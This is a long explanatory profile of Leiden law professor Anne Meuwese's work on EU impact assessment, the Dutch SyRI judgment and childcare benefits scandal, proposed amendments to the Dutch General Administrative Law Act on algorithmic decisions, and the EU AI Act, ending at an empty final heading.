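# Anne Meuwese on public law, algorithm regulation and AI supervision in the Netherlands

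## From EU impact assessment to the Dutch algorithm scandals

Anne Meuwese is a Dutch legal scholar who has been professor of Public Law and Governance of Artificial Intelligence at Leiden University since 1 November 2020. Her early work had little to do with computers. She now writes, mostly in Dutch and often with co-authors, about how administrative law should govern the algorithms that public authorities use, about the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence), and about who should supervise AI in the Netherlands. The background to this work is a 2020 Dutch court case over the fraud-detection system SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents.

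Meuwese took her doctorate at Leiden in 2008 with a thesis on impact assessment in EU lawmaking. She then held postdoctoral posts in Antwerp and Exeter and worked at Tilburg University from 2010 to 2020, becoming professor of European and Comparative Public Law there in 2013. She also leads WetSuite, a project to make computational language techniques usable for legal researchers, mainly on public documents written by branches of the Dutch state, according to her staff page, Leiden University's *Anne Meuwese*. Leiden University's *Anne Meuwese appointed Professor of Public Law & Governance of AI* reports that when she took up the Leiden chair, she named two interests, the extra difficulty new technology poses for authorities with particular responsibilities towards citizens and how AI can help monitor those authorities. The second interest explains some of her less expected conclusions about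 the benefits scandal.

### Impact assessment in the EU

An impact assessment is a structured study of a planned law's likely effects and of the alternatives to it. The European Commission introduced the practice in 2002, on the advice of an expert body, the Mandelkern group. The officials who prepare a proposal first ask whether the problem calls for regulation at all, and then whether the EU is the right level to act. They set out several policy options and estimate the economic, social and environmental effects of each. They consult interested parties and report on the consultation, as the Commission's template requires. Alongside the proposal, the Commission then publishes a report that summarises the findings and shows the trade-offs, for example that the option with the cleanest air also costs industry the most. By the time of Meuwese's thesis, *Impact assessment in EU lawmaking*, the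 Commission had to do this for every major proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council of Ministers were acting on their own commitments to impact assessment.

The EU treaties do not set out any of this. *Better Regulation as Soft Law* (2022) points out that the EU has always run the wider programme, known as Better Regulation, through communications, guidance and reports, so at EU level it is exclusively soft law. Scholars also call it meta-regulation, meaning rules about how to make and manage other rules. *Hard Questions and Equally Hard Solutions?* (Radaelli and Meuwese, 2008) linked its rise to a preference for instruments that prescribe a procedure, with impact assessment as the main example.

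A constitutional lawyer would ask what force such norms have. Meuwese classified the ways EU institutions might use an assessment, then followed four dossiers: the REACH regulation on chemicals, the strategy on air quality, a directive on pre-packaging and the directive on data retention. She also looked beyond the three institutions that make EU law to national institutions, advisory and review bodies, private parties and actors from non-EU countries. She contrasted two views of impact assessment, as meta-regulation and as "soft constitutional law", and concluded that it was becoming a normative force of its own. Roughly, an assessment is a technique for managing rule-making on the first view, while on the second it serves some of the functions of a constitution, because it shapes what the institutions have to justify to each other before they legislate. Four dossiers from the scheme's early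 years are limited evidence for her conclusion, though she claimed only that impact assessment was becoming such a force.

It was uncertain whether courts would use these soft norms. In an article on consultation from her Tilburg years, Meuwese considered one way they might, which another scholar, Alemanno, had explored for impact assessment: the more judges know about how a law was made, the more likely they are to review that process, or at least to use it in their review.

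She returned to the testing of laws in a January 2021 blog post on the childcare benefits scandal, linking it to collecting data on how a law works in practice.

### Kinds of algorithm, and the Awb

A rule-based algorithm follows instructions that people wrote beforehand, such as paying a set amount to households with income below one threshold and rent above another. A learning system derives its rule from examples. If it is trained on ten thousand old files, some marked as fraud, it identifies which combinations of characteristics went with fraud, sometimes in a form that is hard to put into words.

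An authority can use either a rule-based algorithm or a learning system for profiling, which means sorting people by their characteristics to predict something about them, such as the chance that they are cheating. An official who uses a fixed list of ten risk indicators is profiling just as much as one who uses a neural network. The legal difficulties differ, because a lawyer who obtains a rule-based algorithm can compare it with the statute, whereas a learning system may remain obscure even after full disclosure. With either technique, profiling also creates the problem that a person can fall under suspicion for resembling other people.

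The Algemene wet bestuursrecht (Awb), the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, requires public authorities to prepare their decisions carefully and give reasons for them, and courts enforce those duties. Much of this protection applies only when there is a decision. Someone who receives a letter refusing a benefit can file an objection with the authority and then go to an administrative court. SyRI, however, produced flags in a database, which are usually not decisions.

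### The SyRI judgment

Dutch authorities were linking files to find benefit fraud well before SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, "system risk indication") gained an explicit legal basis on 1 January 2014. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, they used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities.

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) sets out the procedure under that legislation. Two or more public bodies, such as municipalities, benefits agencies, the tax administration or the immigration service, formed an alliance and asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to apply the system. They gave the minister their files, which could cover work, fines, taxes, property, housing, civic integration and more. SyRI linked the files and analysed them with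 a risk model. Where the outcome suggested a raised risk of benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law, the minister sent the requesting bodies a "risk report", which marked the person or company as worth investigating. Reports could stay in a register for two years. Human Rights Watch (2020) wrote that individuals had no way of knowing or challenging their scores. They could ask whether the register held a report on them, though nobody notified them, so few would have known to ask.

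How the risk model worked is much less clear. DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) described a system that built profiles from people already caught and searched for others like them, which sounds like a learning system. Meuwese describes risk models with fixed indicators. The court could not determine which it was because the State had disclosed neither the model nor the indicators.

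A coalition of civil society groups and two individual writers had sued the State in 2018, and the trade union federation FNV later joined them. In its judgment of 5 February 2020, the court relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows a state to interfere with it only if the interference is in accordance with the law, has a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. The court accepted the aim of fighting fraud. But it held that a state has a special responsibility to strike the right balance when it applies new technology, and that the legislation failed to do so. It found SyRI too opaque and too hard to verify to conclude that the intrusion was proportionate, and declared that the legislation had no binding effect. The government had also argued that a single data protection impact assessment at the initial rollout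 was enough. Human Rights Watch reported that the court doubted whether one assessment could fit every case.

The claimant organisations went to a civil court because there was no administrative decision to challenge, as Meuwese (2020) explained in *Regulating algorithmic decision-making one case at the time*. They took a risk on a court that can offer more far-reaching remedies. The judges stopped the large-scale use of personal data in a data analysis system, and by her account this was the first successful case of its kind before a Dutch civil court. The administrative courts had also made some progress, though it is of most use to people who have a decision to contest. In the AERIUS cases, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, had established that agencies must actively disclose the basic choices behind automated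 decision-making, and do so in good time.

Most of the case note is about what the judgment did not do. The claimants had asked to see the risk models from specific SyRI projects, but the court referred them to administrative proceedings. It also did not order the State to destroy data it had already gathered, as ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands* records. The claimants' main argument had been about stigma and unequal treatment. Meuwese finds it remarkable that the court treated this as a privacy issue, reasoning that nobody could tell whether the State had neutralised the risk of bias without being able to inspect the model. Above all, the judges explained why SyRI in its existing form fell short but did not say what a lawful system would need.

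Meuwese also finds the government's decision not to appeal "slightly less heroic" given that only a handful of municipalities were using SyRI, no new requests had come in for a while, and *de Volkskrant* had reported that the system had yet to expose a single case of fraud. An appeal also risked a higher court setting more concrete limits. The note ends with a paradox. SyRI overstepped so clearly that the court could strike down the legislation without saying much about harder cases, so the judgment "merely sets the stage for the next judicial battle".

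If courts proceed case by case, someone else has to set the general limits, and Meuwese calls the judgment first and foremost a wake-up call for the legislature. Neither chamber of parliament had debated the substance of the SyRI legislation, despite a warning from the Council of State. OpenGlobalRights reports that several legislators had trouble remembering their involvement when a newspaper asked about it. Because Dutch courts cannot review statutes against the constitution, the case had to rest entirely on a treaty.

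Other scholars read the judgment much as Meuwese does, or more hopefully. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2021) also considers its immediate effects limited. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, see more legal significance in it. They argue that the court incorporated principles from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, into Article 8 and made transparency central to it. The two views are compatible, because a district court judgment that nobody appealed binds the State to little beyond SyRI itself, and later courts can still use its method. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*, which is sympathetic to the claimants, describes the judgment as a valuable precedent against risk profiling and predictive policing.

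A sharper disagreement is over whether opacity was the real problem. The Asser Institute's *Asser researcher writes on the limits of digital surveillance for Het Parool* (2020) summarises a newspaper article in which Dimitri van den Meerssche objected that proactive risk scoring reverses the presumption of innocence. His objection would still apply if the model were fully disclosed, but the court's might not. Meuwese recognised that the judgment left room for a new statutory basis and that the responsible minister was already hinting at a new tool. Appelman and colleagues criticise the government for following the judgment with a proposal that was arguably more invasive than SyRI. Meuwese also saw the government pushing a data-sharing bill against the spirit of the ruling, but she notes that the bill she had in mind dated from before the case began, so it was hardly a response to the ruling.

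### The childcare benefits scandal

SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal (the *toeslagenaffaire*) were separate affairs, though people often mention them together, and algorithms played a different part in each. In the scandal, the harm came from actual decisions, with letters, demands for payment and a right of appeal.

Under a Dutch statute, the tax authority has since 2006 paid benefits for childcare, rent and health insurance as advances based on current income. Recipients must estimate their income and report every change, and if the estimate is wrong, they repay or receive the difference later. In *Evaluatie toeslagenstelsel*, an evaluation for the Ministry of Finance, Kok, Heil and colleagues (2022) describe how the scheme began with great trust in citizens, quick payment and few checks. People abused it, the political climate changed in about 2012, and new legislation gave the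 authority more means to fight fraud.

Officials and courts then read the rules as all or nothing, though the statute did not require this. A parent who could not account for part of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit and have to pay it back. A parliamentary committee of inquiry found in December 2020 that the administrative courts had for years helped to maintain this rigid practice. The Council of State's Administrative Jurisdiction Division changed course only in 2019, and its president later apologised, conceding that it could and should have done so sooner, as reported in Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire*. The Division concluded, among other lessons, that its judges should look more critically at whether an authority's information is correct and complete. The Hague District Court had done something similar when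 it declined to take the State's word for how SyRI worked.

The benefits office used an algorithmic model to select applications for staff to check. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the office had used applicants' nationality as a risk indicator, which was unlawful and discriminatory. In mid-2023 the Dutch government was still informing parliament about a risk model that had run from 2012 to 2014. Such a model affects which applicants officials check, but it does not determine whether a missing receipt costs a family a year's benefit or whether a court upholds that decision. When the Dutch government apologised to the parents, it named harsh rules, biased conduct, the absence of a human touch and a failure to heed distress signals, but did not mention software.

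Some lawyers emphasised the role of institutions. Brenninkmeijer (2021) argued that the tax authority had been able to create its own legal order, and that the highest administrative court had allowed this because it judged cases by the authority's position without properly interpreting the law for itself.

### Meuwese's diagnosis

Meuwese gave a first comment in a regional newspaper in December 2020, a month into her job at Leiden. According to Leiden University's *Anne Meuwese on use of AI by public authorities*, which summarises the interview, she said that government must examine new applications thoroughly before using them, and she called the benefits affair an extreme example of how things go wrong. AI can discriminate without anyone intending it, but if properly programmed it can also recognise and prevent discrimination.

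Meuwese gave a fuller answer in January 2021, after the cabinet had responded to the inquiry by promising openness and *maatwerk*, decisions tailored to the individual. In *Nooit meer een 'schending van de rechtsstaat'?* ("Never again a 'violation of the rule of law'?"), a post on the Dutch constitutional law site Nederland Rechtsstaat, Meuwese (2021) warns reformers of seven pitfalls. She does not try to identify the main culprit, and she expressly leaves aside ministerial responsibility and the functioning of the courts, so the post does not compete directly with a diagnosis like Brenninkmeijer's.

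She describes the causes as a "perfect storm". The system was thoroughly counterintuitive, politicians had set it up in a harsh climate, and the authority ran it with heavy automation, with which it had little experience at the time. The all-or-nothing reading was only one element. She therefore concludes that the lessons do not automatically transfer to other strict regimes, such as social assistance or immigration law, where balancing severity and reasonableness is an old and perhaps impossible task.

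Meuwese is sceptical of the most popular legal remedy, the hardship clause, which lets an authority depart from a rule when the outcome would be too harsh. The Council of State had advised including one as early as 2004, but she doubts that it would have saved many of the parents, at least in the first years. She cites a well-known case in which a woman on social assistance had to repay about €7,000 because of groceries she had received. The act contained a hardship clause, but the authority deliberately did not use it, and the court approved. Such clauses also put the burden on citizens, who must know about them and invoke them, and people differ in what the Dutch call *doenvermogen*, the capacity to act on what one knows. She considers the greatest challenge to be noticing that a case is unusual, which somebody has to do before an official can tailor a decision.

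The evaluation by Kok and colleagues offers some evidence on these points, but it is unclear how far it reflects Meuwese's own views. Leiden's publication list dates it to 2023 and names her as a co-author, while the report itself is dated November 2022 and credits her with a contribution. A letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, calls her the research consortium's legal adviser. The evaluation concentrates on 2016 to 2020 and excludes the scandal itself. Of the 6.3 million households that received benefits in 2020, 1.4 million had to repay something, and about 130,000 found that difficult. The evaluation concluded that the governing act had failed in one of its main aims, to be understandable. In a survey of just over 1,000 recipients, people with more capacity to act had better experiences with the system, while intellectual ability made no difference. Up to the end of 2021, the authority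 had made little use of its power to reduce the sums it reclaimed, which is roughly what Meuwese's doubts about hardship clauses would lead one to expect.

Her most contrarian advice is not to cut back automated decision-making, even though it was, she writes, one of the bogeymen of the affair. She thinks reformers risk expecting too much of human judgement and too little of algorithms, which could pick up signs of discrimination or help predict, strictly as an aid, which cases need individual treatment. The post gives no example of such a system at work, but the evaluation describes a simpler check that needs no machine learning. Since 2022 childcare organisations have had to file monthly reports of the hours used. When these do not match what a parent has declared, the parent gets a warning and can correct the figures before a debt builds up.

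Predicting who needs leniency is harder, and it is still profiling. The authority would have to link personal data and score people, and good intentions would not obviously exempt it from the Article 8 test that SyRI failed. The neighbourhood fraud projects that preceded SyRI's legislation also mixed helping with policing, since according to the minister they were meant to offer care to residents who avoided it as well. Meuwese's position seems defensible if the authority keeps the two purposes apart and can show that it does, but her post does not explain how.

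The last pitfall concerns impact assessment, her first subject. After a scandal, governments tend to add another test that every bill must pass. The cabinet proposed one such test, the *invoeringstoets*, a check on how a new law is working soon after its introduction. Meuwese did not think this was a bad idea, but the Dutch framework for assessing bills was already suffering from its complexity, and she wanted government to be able to identify the bills with a particular risk of unintended effects. She also wanted more use of systems that continuously monitor laws in force. The assessment of a bill should then prepare for that monitoring by asking how to tell whether the law does what it is supposed to do, and which data to start collecting.

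## How administrative law should govern government algorithms

The Awb has no rules specifically for algorithms, so an authority that automates a decision has the same duties as an official working from a paper file. Article 3:2 requires the authority to gather the necessary knowledge of the facts and interests before it decides. Article 3:46 requires the decision to rest on sound reasons, and Article 3:47 requires the authority to state those reasons when it announces the decision.

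The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights reads these duties strictly, arguing that reasons are adequate only if a reader can logically reconstruct the decision from them. On this reading, an authority that could not have reached its decision without an algorithm already breaks the law if it does not mention or explain that algorithm. The ministries responsible for the Awb quote this reading in a consultation paper, internetconsultatie.nl's *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*. As an example of practice lagging behind, the paper describes how the Sociale Verzekeringsbank, which pays state pensions, lists its algorithms in a public register but does not expressly mention them in its letters to citizens.

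### AERIUS and learning systems

The best-known ruling on automated decisions concerns AERIUS Calculator, a program that people had to use to work out how much nitrogen a project would deposit. On 17 May 2017 (ECLI:NL:RVS:2017:1259), the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State accepted that such a program is useful, but feared that the parties would be unequal in court, because someone who sees only a "black box" cannot check how the authority reached its decision. The authority must therefore publish the choices it made and the data and assumptions it used, fully, in good time and on its own initiative, in a form that lets outsiders assess and dispute them.

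In 2018 the Division refined the duty in a second case, known as Blankenburg or AERIUS II. An authority must provide case-specific data without being asked, but it only has to provide standard inputs, base maps and calculation models on request. The Dutch Supreme Court followed the same approach that year in disputes over property valuations.

In *Een Wet op de Artificiële Intelligentie?* (2022), Meuwese and Johan Wolswinkel, professor of administrative law, markets and data at Tilburg, doubt that this rule transfers easily to learning systems. The Division seems to have developed the rule mainly for simpler forms of automation. With more advanced AI, people leave more of the choices to a system that operates independently, so the authority may have less to show. They raise this as a fair question but do not settle it.

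The difficulty is real but only partial. Somebody chose the assumptions in a calculator and can be asked why, whereas nobody decides how heavily a learning system counts a particular characteristic towards a fraud score. People still choose the old files the system learns from, label them, pick the mathematical technique and set the score above which a case goes to an inspector. An authority can publish all of that under the AERIUS rule, and an expert could criticise it, but a citizen would not learn from it why a particular file scored high.

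Privacy law fills some of the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires authorities to tell people about automated decision-making, including profiling, and to give useful information about the logic involved, at least where a decision is fully automated. National law can restrict these rights, for instance for criminal investigation. The GDPR also limits the use of fully automated decisions, but the Dutch legislature created a general exception for those that involve no profiling, which in Meuwese's view considerably weakened the protection. She returned to information rights in profiling with Brinkman, Çapkurt and Bazzi in a 2025 report and roadmap.

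### "Analogue" and "digital" administrative law

Meuwese (2022) sets out her position most broadly in *Artificiële intelligentie en bestuursrecht*, an overview article for administrative lawyers. She describes a dilemma for any authority that wants a computer to make decisions. Rule-based programs are transparent but rigid, and they are less faithful to the law than they look, because programmers have to fill gaps when they turn statutes into code. Learning systems can in theory adapt to unusual cases, but they bring bias and are hard to explain. They also breach the principle of legality almost by definition, because they construct patterns from data instead of applying the legislature's rules. Either way, discretion moves from the official who handles the case to the people who design the system.

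Meuwese thinks it matters less and less whether an algorithm makes a decision or only advises the human who does, a distinction to which the Council of State attaches weight. Because the preparatory phase seems safe, she thinks, authorities are encouraged to use bias-prone systems there. Her example is the benefits office's software, which had several fields for nationality. Staff had filled these in inconsistently, and the first was sometimes empty, so officials got into the habit of calling up all of them, which sometimes meant retrieving a person's second nationality. After the office improved the system in 2015, many users did not immediately change their standard search. No rule required them to look at second nationalities, and a court reviewing a single decision would have had trouble noticing that they did.

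Meuwese borrows Wolswinkel's distinction between "analogue" and "digital" administrative law. On the analogue view, existing norms already cover nearly everything, and the Division merely applied them in AERIUS. An expert she cites told the Dutch Senate that the requirements for a decision should not depend on whether a computer helped to prepare it. If the computer cannot meet them, the authority should improve it or leave the work to people. On the digital view, algorithmic decisions are a separate category that needs its own norms. For example, administrative law has traditionally aimed to prevent arbitrariness, but a digital version might treat randomness as desirable. The tax authority could then use an algorithm to draw a truly random sample of returns instead of checking lower incomes more often.

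An analogue lawyer bans systems that nobody can explain, while a digital lawyer asks whether other software could keep them in check. Ernst Hirsch Ballin, Jurgen Goossens and Eva van Vugt favour an absolute ban, in advance, on certain algorithmic applications. Hirsch Ballin's reason is that a court can annul individual decisions, but a faulty rule in a general work process can treat some group unequally for a long time before anyone discovers it.

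Meuwese concedes that keeping self-learning systems out of direct decision-making is defensible, but she worries about the downsides of a ban and argues that analogue and digital answers can be combined. She does not say in her article where she would draw the line. This is a substantial omission for systems that select people for checks, which most need such a line. She does offer a reply to the problem of slow discovery.

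### AI as a check on government

Dutch law gives people six weeks to object to a decision, but they cannot object to an injustice they do not know about. When the injustice lies in a pattern across thousands of files, someone has to examine those files to find it. Meuwese wants authorities to use AI to check their own decisions for such patterns, including decisions made by humans.

She discusses several techniques. Process mining analyses office software logs and can show where and when in an organisation staff actually take a decision. Bias audits test an algorithm for a known kind of discrimination. More ambitiously, a learning system could search for groups that fare badly but that nobody had previously thought of as groups, and people would then judge whether the difference is wrong. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, made a similar point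 in its opinion on the benefits scandal. It said that biased past decisions contaminate the data, but that nobody would normally find the bias without aggregating those decisions.

The same tools could improve legislation. If software that looks for cases deserving an exception keeps finding the same kind of case, the problem is more a badly drafted law than a need to tailor decisions to individuals.

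In 2022 this was mostly a proposal. Meuwese had at most anecdotal evidence that Dutch authorities used process mining, and she thought claiming that it could have prevented the scandals at the tax authority would go too far. Publishing the results serves accountability, but it can expose individual officials and make an organisation reluctant to learn about itself, so she tentatively suggests limited publication. That leaves much to the authority's own willingness to examine how it works. A check that the authority runs itself and mostly keeps private is useful for quality control, but it does not replace a citizen's ability to contest a decision, which requires information.

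### The proposed amendments

Two years later, in *De A is van algoritme* (Al Khatib, Lokin and colleagues, 2024), Meuwese and three co-authors proposed changes to the text of the Awb that the legislature could make without rethinking the whole statute. They do not think the AI Act makes these changes unnecessary, because it does not cover systems that only follow rules written by people. Dutch authorities use such systems both to take decisions and to select people for checks.

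They leave **Article 3:46**, which requires sound reasons for a decision, as it is. They write that, strictly speaking, it already obliges authorities to explain automated decisions. In most cases the recipient still cannot tell that an algorithm played a part, how it generally works or which rules led to the outcome. Their evidence for some of this is automated letters they received themselves. That evidence is thin, but it fits what the Sociale Verzekeringsbank told the ministries.

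The main amendment is an addition to **Article 3:47**. When an authority has prepared or taken a decision with automated decision rules, selection rules or a selection model, its statement of reasons would have to include:

- notice that it did so;
- the grounds for choosing this automated support;
- an explanation of it in language people can understand;
- an overview of the data about the person that it used;
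- an overview of the statutory provisions underlying the rules or model and the data.

This goes further than AERIUS in two ways. Citizens would get the information with the decision, in time to help them decide whether to object, even if the decision is lawful. The authority would also have to justify using an algorithm. It could only write such a letter if it understood its own system. The paper acknowledges that this takes preparatory work, such as writing out decision rules in ordinary language and tracing each one to its legal source before anyone programs it.

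Al Khatib and colleagues are more cautious about **policy rules**, the published rules in which an authority says how it will use its discretion. Some scholars want authorities to lay down their algorithms in policy rules, and others think a rule-based algorithm already is one. Al Khatib and colleagues object to giving software that status, because an algorithm should only formalise law and policy adopted by someone with the authority to do so. They would rather authorities published the underlying choices. **Article 4:82** was supposed to encourage this, because it lets an authority justify a decision merely by pointing to its fixed practice only if that practice is in a policy rule. After some thirty years, it does not seem to have done so.

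Even so, they deliberately leave open whether the Awb should contain a general duty to adopt policy rules, because it is hard to say when a practice is fixed and such a duty would restrict municipalities. A duty limited to automated decisions or to particular statutory powers would be less drastic, but they would prefer to see first what the new Article 3:47 achieves. For learning systems, they also recommend national rules, possibly in the Awb, on documenting how an authority trains and applies a model, but they do not draft these rules.

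The Council of State goes further, recommending a separate title on algorithmic decision-making in the Awb and a ban on government algorithms too complex to explain. The Institute for Human Rights wants a binding, independent human rights review beforehand wherever an authority really cannot disclose its algorithm. The ministries were more reluctant in their paper on internetconsultatie.nl. They pointed to existing safeguards and suggested that telling people a computer is applying black-and-white rules might cause needless unrest. They also noted that full openness can undermine enforcement.

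The worry about unrest is weak, since the Dutch have received computer-generated tax assessments for decades. The worry about enforcement is more serious, because someone who knows exactly which deductions trigger a check can stay just below the threshold, and the proposed sentence has no exception for this.

### A contested benefit decision

In a hypothetical case, a mother applies for childcare benefit. The benefits office cannot check every application, so it has trained a model on past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. Errors were more common where parents paid a small share of the costs themselves, so the model gives such applications a higher risk score, as the tax authority's real model did. Her application scores above the threshold, so an official asks for her invoices, finds two months missing and reduces the benefit.

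Under present law the letter will probably give the missing invoices as the reason and leave out the score. She can object and see the documents relating to her case. If she then appeals to a court, the office must send it those documents. It is debatable whether they include the model, because her score only determined whose invoices an official would read, whereas the AERIUS calculations fed into the content of the decision. Al Khatib and colleagues think the lawfulness of such a decision depends partly on whether the selection was lawful. But to argue this she would first have to suspect that a model had selected her.

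Under the new Article 3:47, the office would tell her in its letter that it had used a selection model to pick out her application, and why it uses one. It would also list the data about her that went into the model, including her share of the costs, and the provisions it relies on. She could then argue in her objection that parents who pay a small share mostly have low incomes, and that the office is checking poor families more intensively than others. If the office had also published its enforcement policy, she could compare it with the letter.

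She might still lose, because the invoices are still missing. The authors argue that a human check does not put everything right, because the harm starts earlier, with unequal scrutiny and intrusions on privacy, and because a risk score can reinforce the official's own bias. Their amendment addresses that harm only when a decision follows. Someone flagged by a system like SyRI would still receive no letter if no authority took a decision about them.

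### Impact assessments and algoprudence

An authority can assess a system before putting it into use, even when there is no decision. In a 2021 publication, the Council of State suggested that the duty of careful preparation in Article 3:2 may require an authority to carry out an algorithm impact assessment when it develops and uses algorithms for its decisions. Meuwese and Wolswinkel see this as an early sign of how administrative courts might use European AI rules to interpret old principles. The Dutch government already encourages authorities to use its model for such assessments, the human rights and algorithm impact assessment (IAMA).

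Article 27 of the AI Act expressly requires public bodies, private parties that provide public services and some users of credit-scoring and insurance systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected and what harm those people risk. They must also set out how humans will oversee the system and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They then send the results to the supervisor. The duty applies from December 2027, and the Dutch data protection authority was already urging organisations to prepare in August 2026 (Monterie, 2026, *AP waarschuwt*).

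If the Council of State is right about Article 3:2, that older provision could be more useful to citizens than the newer one. It also covers simple rule-based systems, and a person contesting a decision could argue that the authority prepared it carelessly because it skipped the assessment. But the Council's reading is so far only a suggestion, and an assessment can become mere paperwork.

General duties like these do not determine whether a particular indicator is acceptable. Algoprudence, which Meuwese wrote about with Parie and Voogt in a 2024 article, addresses that question case by case. The term, modelled on "jurisprudence", refers to a body of published, reasoned judgements on specific algorithms, meant to guide later cases. The organisation Algorithm Audit issues opinions numbered much like court rulings. Its opinion AA:2023:02:A concerns risk profiling for the re-examination of welfare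 benefits. It was prompted by a Rotterdam algorithm that, according to the regional broadcaster Rijnmond, flagged single mothers for suspected fraud more often.

Al Khatib and colleagues use another of its studies, on the student finance agency DUO, to support their point that risk scores can reinforce human bias later in the process. DUO gave larger grants to students living away from home, and one of its selection rules singled out students by how far their registered address was from their parents' home and from their college. Algoprudence could work this way in practice, with lawyers reusing the reasoning about one algorithm when they assess the next. Algoprudence could also supply some of the detail that the SyRI court left out, but an authority is free to ignore it.

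### The government's plans in late 2026

The obvious place for an amendment is the Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb, a bill to strengthen the protection that the Awb offers citizens. The consultation version would already require authorities to give reasons that the people concerned can understand. The ministries left algorithms out of the bill and covered them in the separate paper because they thought the subject was not yet clear enough to decide whether to legislate. Meuwese and her co-authors submitted a response in July 2024.

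Progress since then has been slow. In December 2025 the government promised the lower house an update on the bill and its implementation costs, which arrived the following September, according to 1848.nl's *Stand van zaken wetsvoorstel Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb* (2026). Gemeente.nu's *Stand van zaken wetsvoorstel Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb* (2026) reported that the cabinet was still working on the bill, and that the bill aimed for better service, a more humane government and easier contact with citizens. Members of parliament then asked when they would receive the additional implementation tests and the decision on the bill's final content, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden over stand van zaken wetsvoorstel* (2026), published on 21 October.

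The technology has moved on since risk models prompted this debate. In her inaugural lecture at the Open Universiteit, *Digitaal disciplineren anno 2026*, Lokin (2026) still thinks authorities should ideally set out the choices behind their selection algorithms in policy rules. She also asks whether the principle of legality leaves any place for generative AI in carrying out legislation. Meuwese's book on generative AI in government is due in early 2027.

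## What the EU AI Act does and leaves open

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. According to Leiden University's *Blog Anne Meuwese on European AI regulation*, Meuwese and Johan Wolswinkel immediately called the proposal a work in progress and a significant step forward. They analysed it at length in January 2022 and the final law in 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state.

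Because the Act covers AI in all sectors, a toy maker, a bank and a municipality may all have to follow it. What each must do depends on how risky the system is and on the organisation's role. A provider develops or markets an AI system, while a deployer uses one under its own authority.

### The risk pyramid

Lawyers usually draw the Act's risk categories as a pyramid. In 2022, Meuwese and Wolswinkel described the top layer in the proposal as four banned practices. The best known were social scoring by governments (rating people's trustworthiness) and real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, such as live facial recognition.

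The second layer contains high-risk systems, which most of the Act's rules address. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. It can also be high-risk because it is used in one of eight fields, which include education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. Under the final text, a system in one of these fields is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The Commission expected 5 to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk.

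Below these are systems that could mislead people. Providers must make clear that a chatbot is a machine, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The bottom layer is everything else, and providers of those systems can voluntarily adopt the high-risk requirements through codes of conduct.

In 2022 Meuwese and Wolswinkel predicted that the proposal would become law with different definitions and wording, but with its main lines and pyramid shape intact.

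### Why the law outgrew the pyramid

In *De Europese AI-verordening*, Meuwese and Wolswinkel (2024) note that their forecast came true and conclude that the risk pyramid no longer describes the law well. Only the banned practices still form a clearly defined category, and even that category grew during the negotiations.

The adopted text bans eight practices instead of four. It prohibits manipulative techniques, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and social scoring, now by companies as well. It also prohibits predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile, scraping faces indiscriminately to build recognition databases, inferring emotions at work or school, and using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political views. The eighth ban, on real-time biometric identification for law enforcement, has a list of exceptions. Most of the others apply only under certain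 conditions. Social scoring, for example, is illegal only if it leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

General-purpose models are harder to fit into the risk pyramid. The 2021 proposal covered systems built for a specific task, because hardly anyone was thinking about something like ChatGPT then. The legislature later added a separate chapter for the models behind such products. Their providers have transparency duties, and must also meet safety requirements if a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act measures mainly by computing power. Some open-source models get exemptions, which suited Europe's own young AI industry. A general-purpose model can be part of a system in any layer of the pyramid. If a municipality uses a chatbot built on such a model to help decide on benefits, the rules for general-purpose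 models, chatbots and high-risk systems could all apply at once, to different organisations.

The third change gave more duties to those who use AI systems. In the proposal, users of high-risk systems mainly had to follow the provider's instructions. Under the final text, these users, now called deployers, must put competent people in charge of human oversight, and public authorities must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. The 2024 text also required providers and deployers of all AI systems to make their staff "AI-literate".

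A deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A municipality that bought a general text-analysis tool and started ranking benefit applicants with it would take on the provider's duties. In an interview before the text was final, summarised in Leiden University's *Anne Meuwese on EU's impending AI regulation*, Meuwese wondered what would count as a substantial change when AI products are constantly updated. The Act defines it as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. This definition helps with planned updates, but much less with a model whose behaviour shifts unexpectedly.

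### Product safety as a second-best choice

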